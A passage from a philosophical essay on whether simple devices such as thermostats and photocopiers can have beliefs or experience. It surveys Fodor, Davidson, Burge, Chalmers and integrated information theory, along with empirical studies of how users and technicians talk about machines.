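The thermostat clearly fails Fodor's test, since temperature figures in many laws of nature. The photocopier's feeler would do better if it picked out paper, since no law of nature is about paper, but it doesn't. The jam check is harder to judge. "Stuck" isn't a physical magnitude, and the processor works it out from a signal and a clock, which looks a little like drawing a conclusion. Fodor could answer that we can describe the processor's four fixed comparisons in terms of lever positions and seconds, without using "stuck" at all.

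But someone could try to do the same to people. On Fodor's account, the woman detects the shirt only through lawful properties, so a scientist might list all the combinations of them that make her think "crumpled shirt" and then stop mentioning shirts. Fodor would deny that any finite list could be complete, because she could also recognise a shirt by touch, in a cartoon or from a friend's description. This is a good reason to use the word "shirt" when we explain what she does. But a machine could have four conditions or four million, and Fodor needs to explain why only an endless list requires representation.

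### What follows from "too cold"

Wilfrid Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), and Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), hold that responding reliably to something, however reliably, is not enough to have a concept of it. Iron rusts in damp air and not in dry air, so it sorts its surroundings into two kinds, but it has no concept of dampness. Brandom compares a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" at red things with a person who says the same words. The person knows that a red thing is coloured and isn't green. She can also give a reason for her claim, and withdraw the claim if someone shows her that the light was misleading. For Brandom, her words express a concept because inferences like these connect them to other claims.

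Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, quote a related argument from the philosopher John Haugeland, who says that "recognition, unlike response, is a normative notion". Recognition can be mistaken in a way that a mere response can't. The contact in a thermostat closes in response to the cold room, the cold air and the straightened strip, so the response doesn't settle which of these the thermostat is supposed to be recognising. Until we know that, we can't say whether it has recognised it correctly.

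A person who believes that the room is too cold can conclude that it isn't too hot, that the heating may be off and that the tomato seedlings are in danger. The thermostat only closes its contact. The copier's processor derives "jam" from a signal and a time, and then stops the motor. But it can't weigh the signal against better evidence, such as the fact that the only sheet has already come out.

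On this view, babies have no beliefs, because they can't give reasons for anything. And if each concept requires others, it is hard to see how anyone could acquire the first. Sellars accepted that a child has to acquire many concepts together. That makes the process gradual, since a two-year-old can draw some of the inferences that go with "cold" but not others, and nobody could say on which day she first had the concept.

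### A coin in the pocket and paper in the tray

Donald Davidson, in *Rational Animals*, also thinks that nobody can have just one belief. He discusses Norman Malcolm's story of a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and runs up a maple instead, but the dog barks up the oak. Malcolm says the dog thinks the cat went up that oak tree. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, so Davidson asks whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. A person could believe one of these without the other, but it is hard to make sense of the question for the dog. Davidson also doubts that the dog can believe anything is a tree without many general beliefs, such as that trees grow, need water and burn.

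These questions are even harder to answer for a copier. Suppose the receptionist filled the top tray on Tuesday. Nothing could settle whether the copier believes that the tray she filled on Tuesday is empty, and the copier has no general beliefs about paper that would make its state a belief about paper.

Davidson then argues that a believer must have the idea of being mistaken. He imagines believing that he has a coin in his pocket, then emptying the pocket and being surprised to find none. To be surprised, he must notice the contrast between what he believed and how things are, and so believe that his earlier belief was false. Merely ceasing to believe in the coin would not be enough. He therefore needs the concept of belief, and with it the idea of a world that does not depend on what he thinks. Davidson holds that having any belief requires having a stock of beliefs, and that nobody could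 have that stock without being open to surprises of this kind.

If someone cleans the copier's lever and restarts the machine, the jam lights stay off. The copier's state has changed, as Davidson's belief about the coin changed, but the copier has no further state that represents the earlier one as false.

Finally, Davidson claims that only creatures with language can have the idea of objective truth. He admits he doesn't know how to prove this, and offers an analogy. If he were bolted to the ground, he could tell an object's direction but not its distance. To find the distance, he would need a line between two positions. In the same way, two creatures who communicate about an object can compare their responses to it, and so grasp that it exists independently of them. Murphy's teaching note *Donald Davidson* illustrates this with monkeys that scream when they see a lion. In poor light, one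 monkey responds to a lion as if it were a gazelle. Another monkey sees both the lion and the wrong response, and so has an example of a mistake, which a monkey living alone could never have.

Davidson accepts that we predict what dogs and even frogs will do by ascribing beliefs to them, and that we have no other practical method. He replies with an example that also counts against Dennett. Someone who knows nothing about a heat-seeking missile may have no better way to explain its path than to say that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. He may be justified in saying so, but he is wrong. Davidson has a better explanation, which is that the missile moves as it does because people with that desire designed and built it. A thermostat's behaviour is likewise explained by the desires of the people who made it and set its dial.

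Davidson's argument is weakest where it moves from being mistaken to having the idea of a mistake. Murphy supports him with the hammer orchid, which has a part that resembles a female wasp, so male wasps try to mate with it. Murphy says that the wasp has no false belief and "just does what it does", since for a wasp there is no difference between mating for its own sake and mating to produce young. That may be right about wasps, but if Malcolm's dog caught sight of the cat in the maple, it would leave the oak and run there, correcting itself without any belief about its beliefs. Davidson insists that such flexibility doesn't show a grasp of the difference between what one believes and what is so, but he doesn't show why a creature must grasp this difference before it can be mistaken.

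### Seeing the same thing as the same

Tyler Burge thinks that Davidson, Sellars's followers and many others require far too much of an animal before they count it as representing the world. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he argues that this representation begins with perception. On his view, as Schwarz summarises it in *Review of Tyler Burge*, an organism can attribute properties to the things around it without language.

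Burge's condition is perceptual constancy, the capacity to represent something as the same even when the stimulation reaching the senses varies greatly. Adams and Maher give an example from research on frogs. Scientists once thought that certain cells in a frog's eye set off its feeding response whenever a small dark spot moved across the retina. Later experiments showed that frogs usually ignore small spots caused by large, distant objects and respond to large spots caused by small, nearby ones. The frog responds, at least roughly, to the size of the object rather than the size of its image.

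This is difficult because the same image could come from a fly nearby or a bird far away. Automatic processes in the visual system favour the causes most likely in the animal's normal surroundings. The animal doesn't reason its way to the answer, and Burge says its visual system no more represents the principles of these processes than the solar system represents Kepler's laws. In an unusual setting, the same processes produce an illusion. To explain both the successes and the illusions, psychologists therefore have to mention what the perception represents and whether it is accurate.

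We can also invent conditions under which a thermostat's state would be accurate, but Burge says that "invoking them gains no empirical traction, yields no empirical illumination". The strip's own temperature, whatever caused it, explains everything the strip does.

The photocopier design that times sheets by pulses from its drive motor allows for the speed of the rollers, but that doesn't seem enough to pass the test. The control system compares a sensor's signal with a count of pulses, and a late sheet always produces the same mismatch between the two, so the system doesn't have to work out lateness from varying evidence. Burge could say that the signal and the count explain everything, as the temperature does for the strip.

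Burge also denies that misrepresentation is a kind of malfunction. In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation*, Burge and Muñoz-Suárez (2014) discuss attempts by Dretske, Fodor and Ruth Millikan to explain representation in the terms of other sciences. Burge answers that the job of a perceptual state is "to get something right, not to get something done". An animal whose alarm at predators goes off too often is often wrong, but it may be fitter if the false alarms make it stronger and more agile. The copier's stuck lever, by contrast, keeps it from doing its job, but on Burge's view the copier doesn't misrepresent anything.

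Adams and Maher argue that constancy isn't enough either. Mammals shiver when their body temperature falls too low. Shivering has the function of indicating low body temperature, and a mammal that shivers when it isn't cold has indicated this falsely. Burge counts shivering as a mere sensory response. The main difference between shivering and the frog's response to size seems to be that the frog responds to something outside its body. Adams and Maher don't see why distance should turn a response into a representation. They also don't think variation in the stimulus makes the difference, since nobody supposes that we represent cubes but not spheres, even though a sphere casts the same shape of image from every side.

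Adams and Maher's other objection is that a constancy mechanism can't correct itself, even though constancy is imperfect and people misjudge the sizes of things in predictable ways. They compare it to a window that someone says should be shut, which falls short of a standard but can't do anything about it. They therefore hold that a system represents something in its own right only if it can change its responses when they are inaccurate. Vervet monkeys may qualify as a group, because there is some evidence that adults punish infants for wrong alarm calls and reward them for right ones. A thermostat can correct the temperature of a room but not its own readings, and the copier depends on a technician to clean its lever.

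### Infants, frogs and salmon

All these conditions exclude the thermostat and the photocopier. This supports the threshold view less than it seems to, because most of these philosophers had thermostats or similar devices in mind and would have rejected any condition that counted them as having beliefs. Infants and animals are a better test, and the conditions give different results for them.

Davidson begins *Rational Animals* by saying that neither a week-old infant nor a snail has beliefs, desires or intentions, and his argument from language implies that dogs have none either. Brandom's condition has much the same result. Under Dretske's condition, a dog has many beliefs, and a baby begins to have them as soon as it learns from what happens to it. Burge thinks both perceive. According to the *Critical notice of Tyler Burge Origins of Objectivity*, he thinks perceptual psychology shows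 that human adults share perception with infants and a large part of the animal kingdom. In *Perception* (2014), he says that representation begins with certain arthropods, and cites evidence that bumblebees achieve some colour constancy in the retina, with almost no processing.

The conditions can't all be ranked by strictness, because an animal may meet either Dretske's or Burge's without meeting the other. Young salmon learn the smell of their home stream and use it to find their way back years later. This resembles the learning Dretske requires, although his examples involve reward or punishment and the salmon's learning doesn't. Burge denies that the salmon perceives the stream by smell, because as far as anyone knows, no state of its olfactory system gives both the direction and the distance of anything. A reviewer of *Origins of Objectivity* thinks Burge is judging smell by the standards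 of vision. To the extent that the frog inherits its response to the size of prey, it passes Burge's test but fails Dretske's.

A defender of thresholds can reply that the conditions apply to different mental states. Burge holds that thought has the structure of a sentence and perception does not, and he ties that structure to the ability to make inferences. An animal might then perceive without believing, and believe without having the idea of a mistake. This removes much of the conflict, but it replaces the single threshold with several, and an animal could meet some but not others.

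Dretske and Davidson also still disagree about belief itself, since they give opposite answers about the dog at the foot of the oak. Davidson says his conclusion gives us no reason to be less kind to animals without language. Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, thinks that whether we should support efforts to treat animals as having moral worth depends at least partly on what they can think and feel. Neither philosopher would defend a condition merely because it excludes thermostats, and a condition that also excludes babies and dogs needs a stronger argument than Davidson claims to have.

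## Whether a thermostat could have experience

None of these conditions for belief involves feeling. Surveys suggest that most people are more willing to attribute knowledge to machines than feeling. In *The Conscious Mind*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1996) suggests that a thermostat may have experience, though he would not claim that it can think.

### From people down to thermostats

Chalmers argues that no account of what a brain does can explain why being a person feels like anything. He looks instead for laws of nature that connect experience with physical processes, and speculates that they concern information. By his definition, a device contains information if it has several possible states with different effects. He proposes that information has both a physical and an experienced aspect, so that differences between experiences match differences between physical states. The obvious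 objection is that compact-disc players, car engines and thermostats also contain information, so they would have experience too. Chalmers could limit the law to certain kinds of information, but he first considers accepting that all information comes with experience.

Chalmers starts with people and moves to simpler and simpler systems. He sees little reason to doubt that dogs have experiences, or even mice, since a mouse can tell many things apart and its brain handles what it sees much as ours does. Mice may have little sense of self, but that is a separate matter. Lizards, fish and slugs make fewer distinctions, so their experiences are presumably simpler. If experience stopped somewhere along the way, it would have to either vanish suddenly in an animal whose perception was still fairly rich, or fade faster than perception, leaving some animals with inner lives much poorer than their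 abilities. Chalmers thinks the first unlikely and the second strange. He finds it at least as plausible that experience and perception get simpler together. The simplest experience would then belong to something with the simplest perception, such as a thermostat, which makes one or two distinctions and acts on them.

Chalmers's thermostat has three states, which lead to heating, cooling and no action, so it would have three different experiences. He compares them to seeing nothing but black, white or grey, but says even this comparison is far too rich. We could not imagine them any better than a blind person can imagine sight. He suggests something like a "flash" of experience, without concepts or thought.

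A wall thermostat that only controls a furnace would have two experiences if we went by the position of its contact. In the eighty-minute cycle, one would last twenty minutes and the other sixty. But the bend of the strip, which moves the contact, also makes a difference, and it can take many more values. Chalmers admits that we can usually find several slightly different sets of information states in one system, depending on how we trace causes and effects. Dennett could accept two rival tables of the thermostat's beliefs as equally good. This is harder for Chalmers, who doubts that it can be indeterminate whether a system is conscious. He would have to choose between the strip and the contact or give the thermostat two sets of experiences. He finds multiple sets of experiences, at least inside a brain, harder to accept than a conscious thermostat.

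Chalmers also answers several reasons for calling the idea crazy. He argues that parents produce a baby's brain without putting experience into it, so building a thermostat without doing so doesn't show that it has none. He also expects that once we understand brains, we will be able to explain everything they do without mentioning experience, so being able to do this for a thermostat doesn't rule out experience there either. If experience began at some level of complexity, he adds, a system with *n* parts might have none while a system with *n* + 1 parts had some, and any choice of *n* would seem arbitrary. Finally, he thinks experience may be a fundamental property, and the other fundamental properties we know of occur even in simple systems.

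### How firmly Chalmers holds this

Chalmers says his argument is "not any sort of demonstration" that thermostats have experiences. He is much more confident that experience is something beyond the physical facts than that it is everywhere. Thermostats might have only "protophenomenal" properties, which are more basic than experience and would combine to produce it. He also suspects the law linking information to experience covers only some information, perhaps only information that a system amplifies until it has large effects, though he thinks thermostats might still qualify.

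Chalmers makes a similar argument, half in jest, in his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*. Lloyd had modelled consciousness with connectionist networks, which consist of simple connected units. Chalmers calls it faint-hearted to stop at networks and asks what it is like to be a thermostat, which also turns an input into an output by a simple step. Lloyd valued networks' ability to store several pieces of information in the same units. Chalmers replies that a simple experience would not need this, and imagines a traumatised creature that can sense only hot and cold but still feels them.

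Chalmers credits Lloyd with seeing that it is hard to say what experience requires. The ability to report it is too strict a condition, since dogs and cats can't report anything. Requiring complexity doesn't help either until someone says what the complexity has to make possible. Chalmers therefore finds it "just possible" that being a thermostat feels like something. But he thinks Lloyd makes a serious mistake in taking such models to explain experience. Lloyd concedes that his network only models experience and has none itself, but neither the network nor a thermostat explains why any process should come with feeling.

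### A photodiode, a camera and phi

Integrated information theory offers a way to calculate which systems have experience. In *An information integration theory of consciousness*, the psychiatrist Giulio Tononi (2004) imagines a person and a photodiode, a light-sensitive device, in front of a screen that turns on and off. Both distinguish light from dark. The photodiode has only two possible states, so its response carries one bit of information, like a coin toss. When the person sees light, she rules out darkness and every frame of every film the screen might have shown. *The Problem with Phi* objects that only Tononi's intuition supports the assumption that the alternatives she rules out matter to consciousness.

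According to Tononi, a conscious system must have many possible states and must also be integrated, so that dividing it loses something. A camera chip made of a million photodiodes has 2^1,000,000 possible states, but nobody thinks it is conscious. No photodiode affects any other, so the camera would work just as well if someone cut the chip into a million pieces. Cutting the connections in a brain, by contrast, would be disastrous.

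Phi (Φ) measures how much the parts of a system affect one another in ways that would be lost if we divided it. In the 2004 version, we split the system in two, put one part into all its possible states at random, and measure in bits how much the other part's response depends on them. We then do the same in the other direction and add the results. After comparing the totals for all possible splits, adjusted for the sizes of the parts, we choose the split with the lowest adjusted total. Φ is that split's total before the adjustment. Two switches that each copy the other would have a Φ of 2 bits, one for each direction, while the camera chip has a Φ of zero.

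Searle objected that information depends on an observer while consciousness doesn't. Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books. In the theory, Φ concerns the effects of a system's parts on one another, which exist whether or not anybody interprets them.

Under the 2004 formula, a detector that only switched on a lamp would score one bit, because it affects the lamp even though the lamp doesn't affect it. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, which presents the third version of the theory, excludes this case by requiring each part to have both causes and effects within the system. A detector that only passes a signal on therefore generates no experience, and neither does a network of any size in which signals travel only forwards.

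The paper's "minimally conscious" photodiode adds feedback. A bright light sends two inputs to its detector, enough to turn it on. The detector then turns on a second part, the predictor, which sends an input back, so a dimmer light is enough to keep the detector on. The photodiode's Φ is 1, and the paper describes its experience as roughly "it is like this rather than not like this". This experience has nothing to do with light, and a temperature detector with the same internal connections would have exactly the same one. The photodiode's experience would also be the same in all of its states, whereas Chalmers expects a thermostat's experience to change when its state changes.

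The calculation in the current version, *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), has two stages. *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) explains them in terms of patches of matter. The first stage measures how much information the whole patch's present state gives about its immediate past and future, beyond what its separate parts give. A patch is conscious only if it scores higher than every patch that overlaps it. The second stage adds up the contributions of all the sets of parts within such a patch, and this sum is Φ. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives a Φ of 0.48 for a mostly feed-forward network and 11,452 for a lattice with many feedback connections.

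The theory has inspired experiments in which researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record its electrical response. The response is widespread and varied in people who are awake, but local and uniform in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. Barrett and colleagues find this encouraging, but note that it also fits weaker versions of the theory and arguably rival theories. The evidence supports a link between integration and consciousness in human brains, but it is far from showing that two connected switches feel something.

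### The wall thermostat and the copier's controller

In a simple wall thermostat, the strip moves the contact and the contact controls the furnace. If we count these as separate parts, nothing inside the case acts back on the strip, so the device resembles the photodiode without feedback and has no experience. The furnace affects the strip only by warming the room, so the feedback loop includes the furnace and the air. Any experience in that loop would belong to the whole heating system, and only if no overlapping patch of metal or air were more integrated.

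Many wall thermostats also contain a heat anticipator, a small resistor that warms the strip while the furnace is on, so that the contact opens slightly early. Such a thermostat closely resembles the minimally conscious photodiode, because the strip and the resistor affect each other. So a thermostat with an anticipator might have a minimal experience while one without it has none, even though both do much the same job.

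The copier's controller does far more than a thermostat, but under integrated information theory that doesn't give it a better claim to experience. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, write that digital computers would experience "next to nothing" even if they behaved exactly as we do. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) gives their reason, which is that each transistor's behavior depends on only a tiny part of the rest of the machine. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a computer would probably divide into many small parts, whatever software it ran. The copier's memory circuits use feedback to hold their values, so a few of them might count as tiny systems, but none would experience a jam, even with a better program for tracking sheets. *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024) still holds that digital computers have the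 wrong architecture for high Φ.

These results treat each device as a diagram with a few parts. Barrett and colleagues point out that nobody has calculated Φ for a real physical system, and they argue that it is not well defined for one. The calculation has to consider every way of dividing the system into parts and states, and each division needs the probabilities of the next state given only the present one. Suppose we describe a thermostat set to 20 °C only as below 19, between 19 and 21, or above 21. Whether it goes up or down from the middle state depends on which limit it reached last, so the present state is not enough to give those probabilities. Adding the position of the contact to the description solves the problem, but the calculation has to cover the other descriptions too. Barrett and colleagues say that the same problem arises for brains.

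They also think the theory implies that every piece of matter belongs to exactly one conscious patch at any moment, though most patches would have almost no content. So even a thermostat that was not conscious as a unit would contain conscious patches or belong to a larger one. But Tononi and Koch had written that not everything is conscious. Barrett and colleagues suggest calling the simplest cases "proto-consciousness", which might ease worries about granting moral standing and rights too widely. They also doubt that the theory can capture the capacity to suffer. This matters less to Chalmers, who argued in a talk reported by SelfAwarePatterns' *Consciousness and moral status* (2020) that anything conscious should have moral status, whether or not it can feel pleasure or pain.

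The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, objects that a simple circuit, if large enough, could have a higher Φ than a person. He compares Φ to a thermometer that reads lower in boiling water than in ice. We would replace the thermometer, because boiling water is one of the examples from which we learn what "hot" means. Barrett and colleagues reply that a high Φ need not mean a rich experience, since a huge grid of inactive logic gates would at most experience an empty, unchanging space. This makes the result less absurd, but it also means Φ alone doesn't measure how conscious something is. The neuroscientist Romain Brette, in *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?*, rejects the numerical scale because he thinks dreaming, being awake and being self-conscious differ in kind.

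### Block's charge of liberalism

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), the philosopher Ned Block raises a more general worry about functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects. If feeling cold were just a state that low temperatures cause and that leads to heating, a thermostat would feel cold. A functionalist can avoid this by requiring a much more complicated set of causes and effects, so Block imagines a system that has all of them. A billion people in China each do the job of a small part of a brain, signalling one another by radio, and together they control an artificial body for an hour. The system has the same functional organisation as a person, but Block doubts that it feels anything. He calls a theory too liberal if it gives minds to things that don't have them, and too chauvinistic if it denies minds to things that do.

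Chalmers holds that, as a law of nature, systems with the same detailed organisation have the same experiences, though he doesn't define experience by its causes and effects. He would therefore have to accept that Block's system has experience, and his view of the thermostat is liberal in the same way about a much simpler system. Integrated information theory avoids this particular result because, as *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) explains, it allows two systems to behave identically but differ in experience. But the theory can also be accused of liberalism for its treatment of a two-part photodiode and grids of gates, and anyone who thinks a computer could be conscious will find it chauvinistic too.

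Block's argument relies on intuition, and Chalmers can reply that it is just as hard to see how a lump of brain tissue could feel anything. Block has a good answer, since each of us knows from our own case that a brain can. We can extend this evidence to dogs and mice, whose brains resemble ours, and more cautiously to slugs. A thermostat resembles us so little that hardly any of the evidence applies to it.

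### Whether experience has to stop somewhere obvious

Chalmers says he can see nothing obviously required for experience that a thermostat lacks. But a required ingredient might not be obvious. When physicists cool mercury, its electrical resistance falls gradually and then disappears at about 4.2 degrees above absolute zero. Before anyone had observed this, 4.2 would have seemed as arbitrary as any other number. In a published exchange of letters with Searle, Chalmers asked which of the brain's properties enable it to cause consciousness. That is a fair question, but our not knowing the answer doesn't show that a thermostat has those properties.

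Integrated information theory even provides an example of a sudden change. Tononi and Koch predict that if someone gradually weakened the connections between the two halves of a brain, at some point a tiny bit more weakening would split one experience into two. They may be wrong, but the prediction is coherent, and so is the idea that adding one part or one connection could take a system from no experience to some.

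Human behavior also provides evidence against inferring experience from perception. Tononi and Koch note that people seem to adjust their grip on an object and type familiar words unconsciously. In these cases the brain makes distinctions and acts on them, as a thermostat does, apparently without experiencing them. Chalmers replies that some other subject inside the same brain may have experiences that accompany these processes. This keeps his proposal consistent with the evidence but makes it harder to test, since the person could never report those experiences.

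## What users and technicians mean when they say a machine knows

McCarthy and Searle disagree about how people talk about machines, as well as about the machines themselves. McCarthy thinks the blanket maker could have dropped the quotation marks around "think", while Searle thinks such talk is harmless only if nobody takes it literally. Neither offers recordings of people using machines. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman filmed people as they used a photocopier for the first time and transcribed what they said. Her study, *Plans and Situated Actions*, appeared as a Xerox report in 1985 and as a book two years later.

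### What two users thought the copier had noticed

Customers had complained that one of Xerox's copiers was too complicated, which puzzled its designers. Suchman spent about twenty hours watching new users in offices and found that she was as confused as they were. She filmed the later study so that she could replay what happened. By then the copier had an "expert help system", a program that displayed instructions on a screen. She gave newcomers jobs that had caused trouble in offices and let them work without her help. Some worked in pairs, which she encouraged because two people sharing a one-person job have to tell each other what they think is going on.

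Suchman arranged her transcripts in four columns. The first contained everything the users said and did that the copier couldn't detect, including all their talk. The second contained the few actions it could detect, such as opening a cover or choosing an option on the screen. The third showed how the copier responded, and the fourth gave the designers' reason for that response. A reader can compare what the users thought the copier was responding to with what triggered the response.

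The program had very little information to work with. It asked users what job they wanted to do and chose a procedure. It then worked backwards from the last step until it found a requirement that the copier's current state did not meet, and displayed the instructions for meeting it. It kept no record of what the users had done and could not detect a document on the glass.

One pair wanted two-sided copies of a bound document. The copier had a large hinged unit for this, with a smaller sliding cover inside it. The screen showed instructions to open the unit, put the document on the glass and close the document cover. They mistook the whole unit for the cover and shut it. Because the unit was now closed, the screen showed the instruction to open it again. They reread the instructions and thought they had done everything. One of them decided that the copier was "supposed to do it by itself",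 and they waited. When nothing happened, she asked, "But why does it want it to release it?" She read on the screen that opening the unit allowed users to place a document on the glass, and concluded that theirs was not on the glass "like it's supposed to be".

Suchman thinks the users believed the copier had noticed a badly placed document and was repeating the instruction until they fixed it. The copier had detected only that a unit was closed. An earlier coincidence may have encouraged the users' belief. One of them had begun to ask where a part was, and a picture of it appeared before she could finish. The picture looked like an answer, but the display had changed because the copier had finished setting its control panel.

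The users were serious, since they were trying to work out what to do next. But their mistake about what the copier could detect doesn't show that they took "want" literally. Someone who was sure that copiers have no minds could have made the same mistake by supposing there was a sensor under the glass. Knowing about every sensor in the machine also wouldn't stop someone from believing that it wanted things.

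Another pair had already copied their bound document onto loose sheets, but the screen still showed the instruction to open the unit for bound documents. One of them expected the copier to go on "after it realizes that we've done all that", but it didn't. Her partner, Jean, suggested lifting the unit and putting it down again, and said, "Maybe it'll think we're done." The first user laughed. Jean tried it, but the screen soon returned to the same instruction. Suchman points out that the trick would have worked if they had also opened and closed the sliding cover.

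Jean planned to give the copier a false belief, and thinking of it this way led her to something worth trying. The description "It only checks the covers" would have been more useful, because she would have known which part to move. Her partner may have been laughing at the idea that a copier thinks, or only at the idea of tricking one.

People can also find intentions where there are none. Suchman describes an experiment in which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel had students ask a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their problems. The counsellor answered at random, but the students found advice in the answers. When two answers conflicted, some decided that the counsellor had learned more and changed his mind. Suchman thinks this helps explain the success of DOCTOR, Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychotherapist, because users supplied most of the meaning they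 found in its replies.

Garfinkel's students meant their remarks about the counsellor literally, and were wrong about what he had advised. The copier's users brought similar habits from conversation. They took a new instruction as a sign that they had done the last step correctly, and a long silence as a sign that they had left something out. Anyone can do this with a machine without having an opinion about whether it has a mind.

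Suchman's pairs had a reason to talk, because they were working together. Karl Scheibe and Margaret Erwin, in *The Computer as Alter* (1979), recorded the spontaneous remarks of forty people who played games against a computer. Nearly all spoke to or about it. They usually referred to the computer as "it", but sometimes as "he" or "you". This shows how easily people talk this way, but pronouns are weak evidence of what anyone believes, since people also say "you" to a car that won't start.

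### People who know how the machine works

Ignorance of the mechanism can't fully explain why people say a machine knows something. Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* points out that computers react at once to what people do, that people control them more and more through language, and that few users can see how they work. But experts, too, need some way to talk about a computer as a whole, because no single event inside it accounts for its overall behavior. Suchman also mentions that people in ancient times credited moving statues with minds and even souls, including people who knew what made the statues move.

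Suchman's own writing is an example of expert talk. She knew exactly what the copier could detect, yet she writes that its sensors "see" users load a document and describes events from the system's "point of view". She puts these words in quotation marks and says beforehand that she is proceeding "without ascribing intent in any way".

The main evidence about technicians comes from *Talking about Machines* (Orr, 1996), a study of those who repaired Xerox copiers. According to Books in Progress, Julian Orr joined Xerox's research centre in 1979 to provide technical support for two machines it was developing, and was studying service technicians by 1984. He found that they solved their hardest problems by talking, above all by telling "war stories" about baffling machines they had dealt with. In one case, a copier kept showing an error code that didn't fit its symptoms, and a technician and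 a specialist exchanged stories about other machines until they found an explanation that fit. *Design by Anecdote* (Orr and Crowfoot) describes a change to working practice that began with a single anecdote.

Orr shows that technicians' talk is part of the repair, but his account of why their stories work doesn't depend on mental words. A story about a misleading error code is useful because the next technician learns from it to distrust the code, whether or not anyone says the machine was confused.

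The repair forum shows more clearly what a mental word can add. The technician who wrote that a Ricoh copier "now thinks that the tray is empty" already suspected the paper-end sensor, so he did not choose "thinks" out of ignorance of how the copier detects paper. He was telling the office worker that the copier was acting as it would with an empty tray, though the tray was not empty. He could say this without specifying whether a broken feeler, a dirty sensor or a bad wire was responsible, which is useful when nobody has looked yet.

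### The little person in the thermostat

If mental talk helps people predict what a machine will do, those who talk this way should understand the machine at least as well as those who don't. *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, by the anthropologist Willett Kempton (1986), provides some evidence about thermostats. Kempton drew on interviews with thirty Michigan households about managing energy, and on eight more interviews, with twelve people, that focused on comfort and thermostats. He found two theories of how a thermostat works. In the feedback theory, it senses the temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep the temperature steady. In the valve theory, it works like a tap, so a higher setting makes heat flow faster. Kempton estimated that between a quarter and a half of Americans held the valve theory, which is wrong about ordinary furnaces.

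People who described the thermostat in mental terms had the better theory of how it works. One farmer said that once the house reached the right temperature, "she'll kick off automatically", and others spoke of the thermostat "feeling it is too cold". Kempton inferred that these people pictured a little person who senses the temperature and works a switch. Heating engineers considered their theory simplified but essentially correct.

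Kempton's clearest example of the valve theory was Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, who compared the thermostat to a gas pedal. If he was cold, he might turn it up high to get a lot of hot air quickly, then turn it down. He sometimes resisted because he felt that using so much heat was sinful, and so he behaved like someone who held the other theory. He thought a house stays at a steady temperature because its occupant has found a setting at which the heat coming in equals the heat being lost. His account left out the idea that the thermostat itself keeps the temperature steady.

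Suppose the room is at 15 °C and the furnace warms it by 6 degrees an hour. The room takes fifty minutes to reach 20 °C whether the dial is set to 20 or 25, but at 25 the furnace then keeps running. Bill would get this wrong, but "it thinks the room is too cold" isn't enough to get it right. A person who thought a room was far too cold might work harder to heat it than one who thought it was slightly too cold. Kempton's picture of a little person gives the right prediction because the person has only a switch, and "the furnace is either on or off" gives the same prediction without the person.

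The interviews are also too few to show that mental talk leads people to the feedback theory. Someone who held the valve theory could say that the thermostat knows he wants more heat and is sending it faster. The feedback theory may instead make mental words more tempting, because it gives the thermostat something to sense and decide, whereas the valve theory treats it like a tap, and nobody is likely to say that a tap feels anything.

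Kempton also examined two years of thermostat records from 26 New Jersey townhouses. In one house, people changed the setting at about the times they got up, went out or went to bed. In another, they seem to have changed it at least once an hour whenever anyone was awake, and over the two years the settings ranged from 61 to 85 °F. Kempton suggests that the second household held the valve theory. But he had not interviewed either household, and he admits that a disagreement about the right temperature could also explain the frequent changes.

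Wrong theories can persist because they often do little harm. Kempton thinks the valve theory may work very well from day to day. Bill would be right, for example, that a higher setting uses more fuel in the long run, since a warmer house loses heat faster. Nearly thirty years later, *Case studies of mental models in home heat control* (Revell and Stanton, 2013) still found people with inaccurate ideas of how their heating worked. Revell and Stanton could match some accounts of the thermostat to Kempton's feedback theory, but the rest were harder to classify.

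### Pressing the speaker

We can observe what people say about machines and what they do next. To learn whether they mean "The copier knows it's out of paper" literally, we can also look at how the sentence can be used in conversation. The tests below rely on a speaker's sense of what sounds right, so readers can try them on themselves.

One test of whether people mean literally that a copier knows something is whether they take it back when challenged. If a man says his lawn is thirsty and someone asks, "You mean it wants a drink?", he will say he only meant it needs water. Someone challenged about the copier will probably say, "Well, there's a sensor." That could be a retreat, but it could also explain how the copier knows, just as "She looked" explains how a colleague knows. People also take back statements they meant literally. A woman who says she knows where her car is may take it back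 if someone asks how she can be sure nobody has stolen it.

The question of whether a machine "really" knows something is still ambiguous. If a copier's jam lights have been unreliable all week, someone who asks "Does it really know there's a jam?" wants to know whether the signal is accurate, and the answer may be yes. Someone who asks "Does it really know, the way you and I do?" wants to know whether the copier has the same kind of state as a person, and many people would say no.

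If "know" had one sense for people and another for machines, using it once for both should sound awkward. "She left in a taxi and a bad temper" sounds like a joke because "in" has two senses there. "The copier and the receptionist both know the tray is empty" is a little comic, but much less so. If someone is on their way to report an empty tray to the copier's control panel, it seems quite natural to tell them there's no need, because the copier already knows. This is some evidence for a single sense. But it doesn't rule out the as-if reading, on which "knows" keeps its ordinary sense and the speaker isn't asserting that the copier knows anything.

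The most informative test of what people mean by "knows" is which conclusions they draw from it. They draw some of the same conclusions about a copier as they would about a person. If the copier knows that the tray is empty, then the tray is empty, and if it turns out to be full, speakers switch from "knows" to "thinks". They also assume that the copier should act on what it knows, so it is reasonable to complain, "It knows that tray's empty, so why does it keep trying to use it?" But "Was it surprised to find the tray empty?" sounds like a joke, and nobody would ask whether the copier had suspected it beforehand.

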